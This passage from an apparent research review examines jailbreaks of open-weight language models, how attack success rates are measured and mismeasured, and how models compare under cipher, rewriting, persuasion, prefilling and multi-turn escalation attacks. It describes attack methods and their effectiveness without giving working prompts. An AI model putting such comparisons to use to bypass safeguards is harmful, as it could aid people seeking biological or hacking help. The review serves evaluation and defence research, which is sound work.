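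After the biological training, the model did better than human experts on long written questions about biological threats. The released model scored zero on these questions because it refused to answer. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, it scored one point higher than a version of the company's closed o3 model that did not refuse, and it scored lower on the others. In tests run with SecureBio, an outside organization, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with web access.

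The hacking results were much weaker. Training improved the model's score on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and o3 still did better. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts in private, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

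OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities available from open-weight models but didn't substantially advance them. This conclusion seems fair. If anything, the comparison with other open models overstated how much gpt-oss added, because OpenAI didn't retrain the rival models in the same way. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, and it acknowledges that more training data or better supporting software might have produced a more dangerous model.

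The conclusion applies to one model at one time and doesn't extend to the stronger open-weight models of 2026. The hacking result is the most out of date. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3. That test differs from OpenAI's, but so large a gain between two releases from the same developer is hard to call marginal.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its "High" capability threshold for biology, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the threshold but was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product from July 2025, as having reached it. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only months, so some may well have reached the threshold since. Each would need its own test because developers remove different amounts of biological material from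 their training data.

OpenAI also warned against looking only at marginal risk. Suppose ten releases in a row each raise a novice's chance of success by one percentage point over the best model already available. Every developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk, but together the releases would have raised the novice's chance by ten points.

### More capable models lose less

The jailbreak tax also seems to shrink as models improve. The most direct evidence for open-weight models comes from FAR.AI's stress test, in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all of its normal ability when jailbroken. Struppek and colleagues give no scores for this retained ability, but they report that the jailbroken model also used its reasoning to write detailed answers about severe threats.

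In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and asked them harmless biology and science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from outsiders who had attacked Anthropic's deployed safeguards. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a careful attacker would. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, while the strongest, Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning, lost 7.7%.

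This is partly because 19 of the jailbreaks disguised the question with a code or cipher. Weaker models often failed to decode the question, so they never answered it. Most of the other jailbreaks reduced performance by less than 10% for every model more capable than Haiku. Longer jailbreaks generally reduced performance more than short ones.

This appears to contradict Nikolić and colleagues, who found that the tax was about as high for the largest Llama model as for smaller ones. But both results may be right, because the Llama models were all weaker than the best Claude models and the two teams used different attacks. A stronger model can decode a cipher, but even an excellent model can't recover part of a question that the attack has lost.

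Zhu and colleagues also found that jailbreaks still reduced the models' performance. Across all the models, the loss averaged 21.8% on questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test of a version of Opus 4.6 as an agent, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40%. The loss may be larger on long, complicated projects than on single questions, though the test covered only one task.

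Even so, a much stronger model that loses some of its ability under attack can still be more useful to an attacker than a weaker model at full ability. Opus 4.6 did better on every test under attack than Sonnet 4.5 did normally. One automated attack, which searches for a string of text that gets past the filters around the model, reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on the tax when arguing that a model is safe. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the same advice but relies on earlier research for it.

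The study covers only Claude models, but the trend probably holds for open-weight models, and their users may lose even less. Many complicated ciphers are designed to hide a request from filters. Someone who hosts a model has no such filters to evade and can use a simple prompt, a prefilled opening or an altered copy of the model.

### What people achieve with a model's help

A model can give correct answers without helping anyone do the work, so the best test of uplift is an experiment with people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest and longest randomized trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The trial compared novices with and without access to language models on a series of tasks. Three of the tasks formed a simplified version of reverse genetics, a technique for reconstructing viruses from genetic material.

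Access to the models did not increase the share of people who completed those three tasks. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any individual model. This makes sense because much laboratory work depends on practical skills that a video can show better than text, such as keeping samples sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

This is the strongest evidence that impressive answers may not lead to harm, but it isn't conclusive. Very few people in either group finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference. In exploratory analyses, the participants with access to models also got further through the procedures. With more time or better models, some of them might have finished. The trial used models from mid-2025 and doesn't show what a trained biologist could do with them.

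Researchers can collect more data by keeping the work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) studied 57 self-described biology novices this way. Ten answered written questions, and the rest did coding and agentic tasks. Such a study can measure help with planning and analysis, but it leaves out the practical skills that novices need in a laboratory.

### Which harms depend on a good answer

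The argument is strongest for biological and chemical weapons. A small error can ruin the work, a novice may not notice it, and finding it by experiment takes time, materials and skill. A high attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that many more people could build such a weapon. It is still concerning, because the potential damage is so large that even a very small uplift could matter, and because people with some training can correct mistakes that would stop a beginner.

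The argument is weaker for hacking, because attackers can find out quickly whether an answer works. They can run the code on a practice system, give the error message back to the model and try again. A model that is wrong nine times out of ten may still be useful if each attempt takes a minute. When Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the risk from finding vulnerabilities was low, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically. Both assumptions need checking again now that open-weight models can exploit real flaws.

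The argument hardly applies to harassment, propaganda and many kinds of fraud, where the text itself does the damage. A threatening message doesn't have to be correct, and a false news story or a scam email is false by design, so the jailbreak tax matters little as long as the writing is fluent.

People could write such things before language models existed, so it is still worth asking how much risk the models add. The answer depends mostly on effort and scale. If a fraudster needs ten minutes to write a convincing personal message, writing 10,000 takes almost 1,700 hours, while a model can produce them in a small fraction of that time. Existing defences limit some of the added harm, since an email filter can block a scam whether a person or a model wrote it. They offer less protection to someone who receives hundreds of abusive messages written to hurt them personally.

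## What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate depends heavily on the test as well as the model. The tester chooses the requests, the number of attempts, the settings under which the model generates text, and the judge that scores the answers. The tester also decides how harmful an answer must be to count and how to combine the results into one percentage. These choices can affect the rate more than the attack does. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak. The model gave harmful answers to none of them when each was asked once, and to all 50 when each was asked 100 times, according to a crude judge. With a more careful judge, the second figure fell from 100% to 50%.

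### The requests

A language model wrote the 520 requests in AdvBench, one of the most widely used sets of harmful requests, and many of them repeat each other. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* counted 24 that ask for bomb-making instructions. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that more than 45% of the requests were nearly identical to another, and more than 11% were almost exact copies. A model that has learned to refuse one such request gets credit for it repeatedly, so AdvBench provides less information than 520 distinct requests would.

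AdvBench and HarmBench also use wording that makes the harmful purpose obvious. Golchin and Wetter, who work for the data-labelling company Labelbox, had a model rewrite the requests in neutral language while keeping their purpose, sometimes by moving them into an invented setting such as a game. Across ten models, the average attack success rate rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench and from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench. They conclude that the original requests make models look safer than they are. One could equally call the rewriting a jailbreak, in which case the result mostly shows that models refuse direct requests more reliably than disguised ones. On either interpretation, a low attack success rate on openly criminal requests is weak evidence that models will refuse people who word their requests more carefully.

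In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to cover more kinds of harm, with 400 text requests and 110 that include an image. A quarter of the text requests ask for copyrighted material. A model that reproduced copyrighted text on demand and refused everything else would therefore fail 25% of the text requests, the same score as a model that complied only with 100 requests for help with crimes. Another quarter of the text requests come with background documents. A search engine could hardly answer these, so they come closer to measuring what a model adds beyond search.

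StrongREJECT has 313 requests in six categories, all of which anyone with internet access could answer well within an hour. This makes the answers easy to grade, but a successful attack is then stronger evidence that the model will comply than that it gives users help they couldn't easily find elsewhere.

FAR.AI's *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller set of 179 requests that a model should refuse in any wording, covering biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that many requests in older sets are dual-use, meaning that a legitimate user might want the same information. An attacker can leave out the harmful purpose, get an ordinary answer and use it anyway, which makes attacks based on rephrasing look very effective. In internal tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that many jailbreaks helped much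 less with ClearHarm's requests, though they gave no figures.

Some test sets contain requests that developers don't clearly forbid. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined the 160 supposedly harmful requests in a 2024 comparison of jailbreaks by Junjie Chu and colleagues. One is about how creators of adult content manage their online presence. Of the ten requests about politics, one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were fine. Models answered 31% to 52% of the 160 requests without any jailbreak, which may be due more to the requests than to the models.

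### Attempts and sampling settings

A common rule counts a request as a failure if any of the model's answers is harmful. With n requests and K answers to each,

ASR(K) = requests for which the judge flags at least one of the K answers ÷ n

This is a share of requests, and it can be far higher than the share of answers that are harmful. If every answer to a request has the same independent probability p of being harmful, then

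P(at least one harmful answer) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 90 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.6% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 59.5% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 40.1% | 99.0% | 100% |

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 90 attempts will succeed about 60% of the time, even though no single attempt is more effective. People who run an open-weight model themselves need little more than computing time to make 90 attempts.

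An attack's average success rate on single attempts doesn't determine its success rate over many attempts, because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose 1% of single attempts succeed overall. If every request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, about 60% of requests will succeed at least once in 90 attempts. If one request in a hundred always succeeds and the others never do, only 1% will succeed, even with 90 attempts each.

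Sampling settings can change this spread. The main one is temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less likely token. At a temperature of zero, called greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely token, so repeating a request produces the same answer. Chouldechova and colleagues varied the sampling settings of two Llama 2 models. The success rate for single attempts stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate over 49 attempts rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made harmful answers less likely for many requests, but gave many others that had practically no chance of success a slight chance on each attempt, which adds up over 49 attempts.

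Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues for comparing success rates that were measured differently. The paper reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack on Llama 2 and 31% for an older attack that searches for adversarial strings. The 89% came from choosing the best of 392 answers to each request, and the 31% from a single answer. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. The new attack may still be better, but these figures can't show that it is.

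An attack should also succeed more often than simply repeating the original request. When Junjie Chu and colleagues' 160 requests were sent to Llama 2 unchanged, 50 times each at a very high temperature, the judge flagged at least one answer for 83% of them. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original comparison had reached 88% with a different judge. The 83% figure is a poor measure of danger, because high temperatures can produce nonsense that a judge mistakes for help and some of the requests were harmless, but it is still a reason to doubt that the jailbreak added much.

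Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine evaluation set-ups in earlier papers. Answer length alone could change success rates by up to 30% when the judge searched for set phrases. Their benchmark, HarmBench, therefore fixes the length at 512 tokens and uses greedy decoding. This makes results repeatable, but it probably understates what a patient user could get, because anyone running an open-weight model can choose any temperature.

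### The best attack and any attack

Testers who try several attacks can combine the results in two ways:

best single attack = highest share of requests that one attack breaks

any attack = share of requests that at least one attack breaks

Suppose one attack works on requests 1 to 6 out of ten, and another works on requests 5 to 9. The best single attack has a success rate of 60%, but at least one of the two works on 90% of the requests. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, the best of 37 attacks scored about 0.74 out of 1 against each of three models, but choosing the best attack for each request raised the scores to between 0.95 and 0.99.

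The success rate for a single attack shows how often someone who copies one jailbreak from the internet would succeed. The rate at which at least one attack works shows how often someone would succeed if they tried every attack and could recognise a good answer, which a novice asking about pathogens may not be able to do. Adding attacks to a test can raise this second rate but never lower it, so using it to compare models is fair only if the tester used the same list of attacks on each.

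### Judges and thresholds

The simplest judge searches an answer for common refusal phrases and counts a success if it finds none. It therefore counts nonsense and answers to a different question as harmful. More careful judges are usually language models, either trained to classify answers or given written instructions for doing so. Xu and colleagues specify that a judge should compare the answer with the original request and ignore the disguised version, because the disguise can hide what the attacker wanted.

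StrongREJECT's judge decides whether the model refused and rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing − 2) ÷ 8

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Suppose an answer doesn't refuse, and the judge gives it 4 for being specific and 3 for being convincing. Its score is (4 + 3 − 2) ÷ 8, or 0.625.

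Whether this answer counts as a success depends on the threshold. It does for Nguyen and colleagues, who count every score above 0.5, but not in *STACK* (2025), which describes attacks on the filters around models and counts only the maximum score. A set of mediocre answers could have a success rate of 100% under the first rule and 0% under the second. Neither rule checks whether the answer is correct, and the judge has instructions to choose the higher rating when in doubt.

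StrongREJECT had five people rate each of 1,361 answers to test how well judges match human opinion. The middle column shows how far each judge's average score was above or below the raters', on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how closely each judge's ranking of jailbreaks of GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the raters' ranking, from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

| Judge | Average error | Agreement on ranking |
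|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 rating of harmfulness | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT with written instructions | +0.01 | 0.85 |

Searching for refusal phrases greatly overstated attack success and tended to rank less effective jailbreaks above more effective ones. The last two judges did well, at least on these models and attacks.

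A judge can be accurate overall and still make two equally safe models look different. The rate it reports is, on average,

reported rate = c × t + f × (1 − t)

where t is the true rate, c is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. For one model it catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, so it reports a rate of 46%. For the other it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, and it reports 60%.

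This kind of error may affect real comparisons. In one cited example, an attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge. According to a judge based on ChatGPT, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reverses the order. At least one of these judges must be unsuitable for comparing the two models.

Repeated sampling magnifies the effect of a judge's false alarms. Suppose a judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless answer. If a tester collects 100 answers to every request and all of them are harmless, the judge will still flag at least one answer for about 63% of the requests (1 − 0.99^100).

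### Eight attacks and three judges

Nguyen and colleagues show these effects most clearly. They tried eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 requests from an AdvBench subset without near-duplicates. Three judges scored the responses. The first searched for refusal phrases, the second was a classifier trained on human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, and the third was Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT instructions. The figures below are averages over the three attacked models.

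| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Revision by a second model (PAIR) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rephrasing by the target model | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Optimized string (GCG) | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Evolutionary search (AutoDAN) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
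| Persuasion (PAP) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Examples of harmful answers (ICA) | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Two of the judges ranked translation as the best attack, and the third ranked it as the worst. The team read the 50 answers from Vicuna that the classifier's selection tool had scored as most harmful, and 31 of them just translated the request back into English. Such an answer contains no refusal, but it only gives the attacker their own question back. StrongREJECT had already described a similar problem. Its attempt to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for translating requests to GPT-4 into Scots Gaelic produced mostly empty or incoherent answers.

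Qwen3-30B was not always the strictest judge. For nested fiction, it reported a 37.3% success rate, while the classifier found no successes. Without human labels for each answer, nobody can tell how much of this disagreement comes from mistakes and how much comes from different definitions of harm. Qwen3-30B also wrote the persuasive prompts and guided PAIR, so it was grading attacks it had helped produce.

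In a second experiment, the team changed how many answers each attack could get from Vicuna per request, and used Qwen3-30B as the judge. Initially, nested fiction got one answer and succeeded on 32% of requests, while rephrasing got up to 25 and succeeded on 64%. When both got up to five, nested fiction rose to 66% and rephrasing fell to 16%. The five-answer limit also cut rephrasing from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

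The earlier experiment with 100 unchanged requests per question used a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running models at home. The three judges reported success rates of 100%, 80% and 50%, and one team member's informal reading suggested about 42%. If every request had the same chance of success, a 50% rate over 100 attempts would imply a chance of about 0.7% per attempt. A test that asked each of the 50 questions once would then find no harmful answers about 70% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that refusal training may make harmful answers rare without ruling them out, which would also follow from the argument for a ceiling on refusal training.

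These percentages should not be applied to frontier models. The three models tested were small, and two date from 2023. The team ran each experiment once and did not check the Qwen3 judge's accuracy. The records also leave some doubt about which answers each judge received. A more capable model might understand a translated request well enough to answer it, and the judges would then disagree less.

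The effect of repetition also seems to vary greatly among newer models. In FAR.AI's prefilling study, 115 direct attempts succeeded on most requests for DeepSeek-R1 but on only one in 179 for gpt-oss-120b. That low figure suggests that FAR.AI's pair of judges almost never mistook an ordinary refusal for harmful help, since even rare mistakes would have added up over 115 attempts. For frontier models too, more attempts can't lower a rate that counts a request as broken if any attempt succeeds, and a judge's false alarms accumulate whatever the model's size.

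### How often judges are wrong

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that judges may be much less reliable on attacked models than earlier checks implied. It uses 6,642 human labels for answers from four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, under four attacks and plain repeated requests. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four common judges were right only slightly more than half the time on average. The HarmBench classifier, which had matched people well in the StrongREJECT comparison, correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's.

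This contrast is partly due to how the answers were selected. People labelled only answers that a version of the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged, which left out the many plain refusals that any judge would get right. The judges would score far better on a typical mixture of answers, but errors on flagged answers matter most, because those are the answers counted as successes.

The paper corrects an attack success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N, an attack that makes small random changes to a request and tries up to 10,000 times, had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. The size of the problem is unclear because the paper counts 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers as harmful, which is 22%, but gives the percentage as 78%.

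Using several judges doesn't solve the problem, because they often make the same errors. Checking several flagged answers to each request helps more. If precision is 40%, a request with one flagged answer has a 40% chance of being a real failure. With five flagged answers and independent errors, the chance that at least one is harmful rises to 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%.

More capable judges may do better. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 both as targets and as a panel of judges. An attack counted as successful if at least two of the three judges scored it 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Attacks succeeded in four of 15 conversations, and all three judges agreed each time. They disagreed mostly about whether a refusal was firm or polite, which doesn't affect the success rate.

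That is mildly reassuring, but there were only four successes, and there are no human labels to check the judges against. The modified Llama model that wrote the attacks also refused to write three of those aimed at Gemini, so Gemini faced fewer attacks than the other targets and may have looked safer than it was. In earlier trials with longer conversations, the attacking model gradually drifted from its goal and began thanking the target for its insights. Testers who report only the planned number of attempts would miss both problems.

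### How much a small test can show

A small test leaves the true failure rate uncertain, even with a perfect judge. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it refuses all 30 requests in a test is (1 − p)^30. This chance is 5% when p is 9.5%, so a test with no failures in 30 requests only rules out failure rates above 9.5%, at 95% confidence. With no failures in 179 requests, the upper limit falls to about 1.7%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take almost 3,000 requests without a failure.

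Middling rates are uncertain too. With StrongREJECT's 313 requests, a tester can estimate an average score to within about 0.05 at 90% confidence. With 50 requests, as in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points at 95% confidence. Owiredu-Ashley's four successes in 15 conversations are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 55%. These calculations treat the requests as a random sample of what attackers might ask. AdvBench's duplicates make the real uncertainty larger, and no calculation corrects for kinds of requests the tester left out.

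### What a report must state

A single harmful answer, checked by a competent person, is enough to prove that a model can fail. A claim about how much room for improvement remains requires much more evidence, because it depends on the attack success rate as a measurement. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, rates can be compared only if they describe the same kind of success under the same conditions and each measures it accurately.

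To meet the first condition, a report has to identify the requests and explain why a model should refuse them. It has to give the exact model and its sampling settings, what the attacker could control, how many answers the attacker received, and when the attack stopped. It should also state whether the rate counts answers or requests, and whether it describes one attack or the best result from many. It should include calls to other models, because two attacks can use the same number of answers from the target while one needs far more computing.

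The second condition requires the judge's exact version, instructions and threshold, and its error rates against human labels for each model and type of attack. Labels from another test aren't enough, as the HarmBench classifier's uneven results show. If a single flagged answer makes a request count as a failure, the tester needs to check the judge on the whole set of answers, because a small error rate per answer can become a large one per request. The number of requests and the variation between repeated runs show how much of a difference might be due to chance.

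Nguyen and colleagues also recommend testing unchanged requests with the same number of attempts as the attack. Suppose a jailbreak gets harmful output for 70% of requests within 50 attempts, and repeating the unchanged requests 50 times gets it for 60%. The model could improve by 70 points under that attack, but the disguise accounts for only ten of them. Training the model to recognise that disguise would leave most of the failures in place. Results at several budgets, such as one, ten and 100 attempts, would show whether a better model has stopped failing or only takes more attempts to fail.

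Estimating how much a model could realistically improve by comparing it with another model requires the full test details for both, including the number of requests and the judging method. It also requires the rate at which each model answers legitimate requests. FAR.AI didn't report the number of requests or the judging method for its stress test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so another developer couldn't run the same test to show how many of the failures its own model avoids.

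## Whether newer open-weight models are harder to break

Some newer open-weight models resist known jailbreaks far better than most open-weight models of 2025 did. The improvement depends heavily on the developer and shrinks when an attacker disguises a request in an unfamiliar way. None of the main tests applies the same attacks to every generation of models, so the evidence comes from several kinds of test with different requests, judges and conditions.

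### Government tests of DeepSeek and GLM

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, its May 2025 revision R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI still called R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, even though V3.1 was newer.

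The most useful comparison would be between DeepSeek and gpt-oss, because anyone could download both in 2025. CAISI's announcement gives no separate figure for gpt-oss, but if 8% is the average of all four American models, gpt-oss can't have answered more than 32% of the requests, even if the other three answered none. That would put it at least 62 points below the 94% CAISI reports for DeepSeek. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives a range of 5% to 12% for the American models, which would put gpt-oss at 12% or less. However, its range for DeepSeek is 95% to 100%, which doesn't match CAISI's 94%, so its figures may come from a different part of the evaluation.

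In July 2026, CAISI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released three weeks earlier. The testers wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, including attack code, sabotage and getting past common defences. Each request stated a malicious or unauthorized purpose, because many hacking tasks also have legitimate uses. GLM-5.2 fully complied with a small share of the requests, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.

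CAISI also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained by checking them for keywords specific to each request. The best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed than its answers to plain requests.

The results for biology were weaker. Both with and without a jailbreak, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than the other Chinese models tested, but many more than the American models, and in more detail. CAISI measured compliance and detail but did not check whether the answers were correct.

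DeepSeek's 94% and GLM-5.2's much lower rate don't establish a trend, because the developers, requests and jailbreaks were all different. CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, which are about the same age, is more informative. CAISI tentatively found GLM-5.2 harder to break, though the test was so small that each hacking request accounted for 3.3 percentage points. The finding fits the result of Struppek and colleagues, who broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a jailbreak written for its predecessor. Z.ai seems to have trained its model against public jailbreaks more successfully than DeepSeek did.

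### Known jailbreaks

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) has the largest recent comparison of how well models resist known attacks. It ran 121 models through 46 tests of safety, security and privacy. Each model's jailbreak score is the average of three tests, which use the kinds of trick that Wei and colleagues described in 2023, requests written in codes and ciphers, and PAIR, the automated rewriting attack. A model that resisted every attack would score 100.

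The five Qwen3.5 models with at least 4 billion parameters scored between 98.6 and 99.5. The 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss scored 91.9, DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 51.8, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 47.8. Among closed models, the one labelled Claude-4.5 scored highest, at 98.5, and the one labelled GPT-5 scored 90.2.

Those labels are misleading, because Deniz and colleagues mostly tested the smaller, cheaper versions of closed models. Their Claude-4.5 is Haiku 4.5, their GPT-5 is GPT-5-mini and their Gemini 3 is the Flash version. On these attacks, Alibaba's open-weight models matched or beat small closed models from late 2025, but the results don't show how Qwen3.5 compares with the strongest models from Anthropic or OpenAI.

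Qwen3.5 may also be less robust than its scores suggest. Its jailbreak score jumps from 62.8 for the 2-billion-parameter version to 98.6 for the 4-billion version, while its score on ordinary safety tests falls from 96.3 to 85.2. A change this abrupt might come from the way the test ran the models. Deniz and colleagues limited each response to 2,048 tokens, and a model that reasons at length could reach the limit before it gives any answer. They also sent each prompt only once, with the temperature at zero, so the scores only cover attackers who make a single attempt.

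Google's Gemma models give a clearer picture of change over time, because the same test covers three generations of similar size.

| Model | Year | Jailbreak score | Score for answering legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 2024 | 67.0 | 73.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 | 48.0 | 94.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 73.6 | 85.3 |

Gemma 3 was easier to break than Gemma 2 and also refused far fewer legitimate requests, so Google may have loosened the model's refusals in general. Gemma 4 did better than Gemma 2 on both measures. This is good evidence of real progress, since Google can't have achieved it just by making the model refuse more. Meta's models show no such progress. Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.4, and Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model released nine months later, scored 56.4.

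### Unfamiliar disguises

A model that resists known jailbreaks may recognize harmful requests in general, or its developer may only have trained it on those jailbreaks. Testing the model on harmful requests disguised in new ways can help distinguish these possibilities.

*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) takes harmful requests from AILuminate, an established safety benchmark, and uses DeepSeek-V3.2 to rewrite them in five styles drawn from literature, philosophy and theology. The rewritten prompts hide the harmful goal inside an academic exercise, such as interpreting a text. The attacker needs to control only the user's message and doesn't revise it for each model, so this is a static attack, though an unusual one.

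Across 31 open and closed models, the original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time, and the rewritten prompts that disguised them succeeded 55.14% of the time. The benchmark's headline figure for disguised requests is slightly higher, at 55.75%, but the figure for the rewritten prompts alone is a better comparison with the originals. Success rates ranged from 36.8% for the least effective style to 64.7% for the most effective.

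Results varied widely between the models in these averages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave harmful answers to 9.2% of the rewritten prompts and Gemini 3 Flash to 81.0%, so some closed models did worse than most open ones. The table below compares seven models that also appear in *aiXamine*. All figures are failure rates, so lower is better. The first three columns of figures show 100 minus the *aiXamine* score.

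| Model | Known tricks | Codes and ciphers | PAIR | Humanities-style rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | 0.5% | 0.1% | 4.0% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 29.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.2% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 55.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.4% | 8.6% | 28.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.7% | 24.6% | 53.0% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 16.9% | 38.9% | 88.9% | 72.6% |
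| Gemini 3 Flash (closed) | 5.1% | 3.9% | 80.0% | 81.0% |

Most of these models failed on almost none of the known tricks, so their failure rates on that test give little idea of how they handle the rewritten prompts. For example, gpt-oss-120b failed on 0.2% of the known tricks and 55.6% of the rewritten prompts. PAIR is a better guide. It ranks the models in nearly the same order as the humanities test, which suggests that robustness partly carries over to new disguises. Qwen3.5 does seem harder to break than most other open-weight models, but its 29.3% failure rate is much worse than the near-perfect score in *aiXamine* would suggest.

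Newer models from the same developer were not always harder to break. DeepSeek V3.2 came out about six months after R1-0528 but failed slightly more often, at 74.5%. A low failure rate on plain requests also did not mean a low rate on rewritten ones, so testing only plain requests might have made Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 look safer than Anthropic's three models. Kimi failed on 74.1% of the rewritten prompts, 72.5 percentage points more than on the originals, which implies a rate of about 1.6% on the originals. By the same calculation, Anthropic's models failed on about 2.7% of the originals, but on only 16.7% after rewriting.

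The benchmark probably overstates how often the models gave dangerous help. Three open-weight models judged the answers by majority vote, with instructions to label an answer unsafe when in doubt. Their prompt included the answer but not the original request, so they couldn't check whether the answer served the attacker's purpose. The requests also include election, legal and financial advice, where the line between harmful and acceptable answers is less clear. Still, the failure rate for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was 57.5%, slightly above average, and the gap between models was wider in this category. DeepSeek V3.2 failed on 90.7% of these prompts and Qwen3.5-27B on 26.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 failed on none.

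### Longer conversations

In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) at Cisco tested eight open-weight models in two ways. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts from a private collection, then held conversations that usually lasted five to ten turns. In the conversations, an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote the attacker's messages, adapting them to the replies. It used five strategies, such as escalating gradually or splitting a request into harmless-looking parts, to pursue 96 malicious goals. It also judged whether the attack had worked.

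| Model | Single prompts | Conversations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% | 6.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% | 6.2 |
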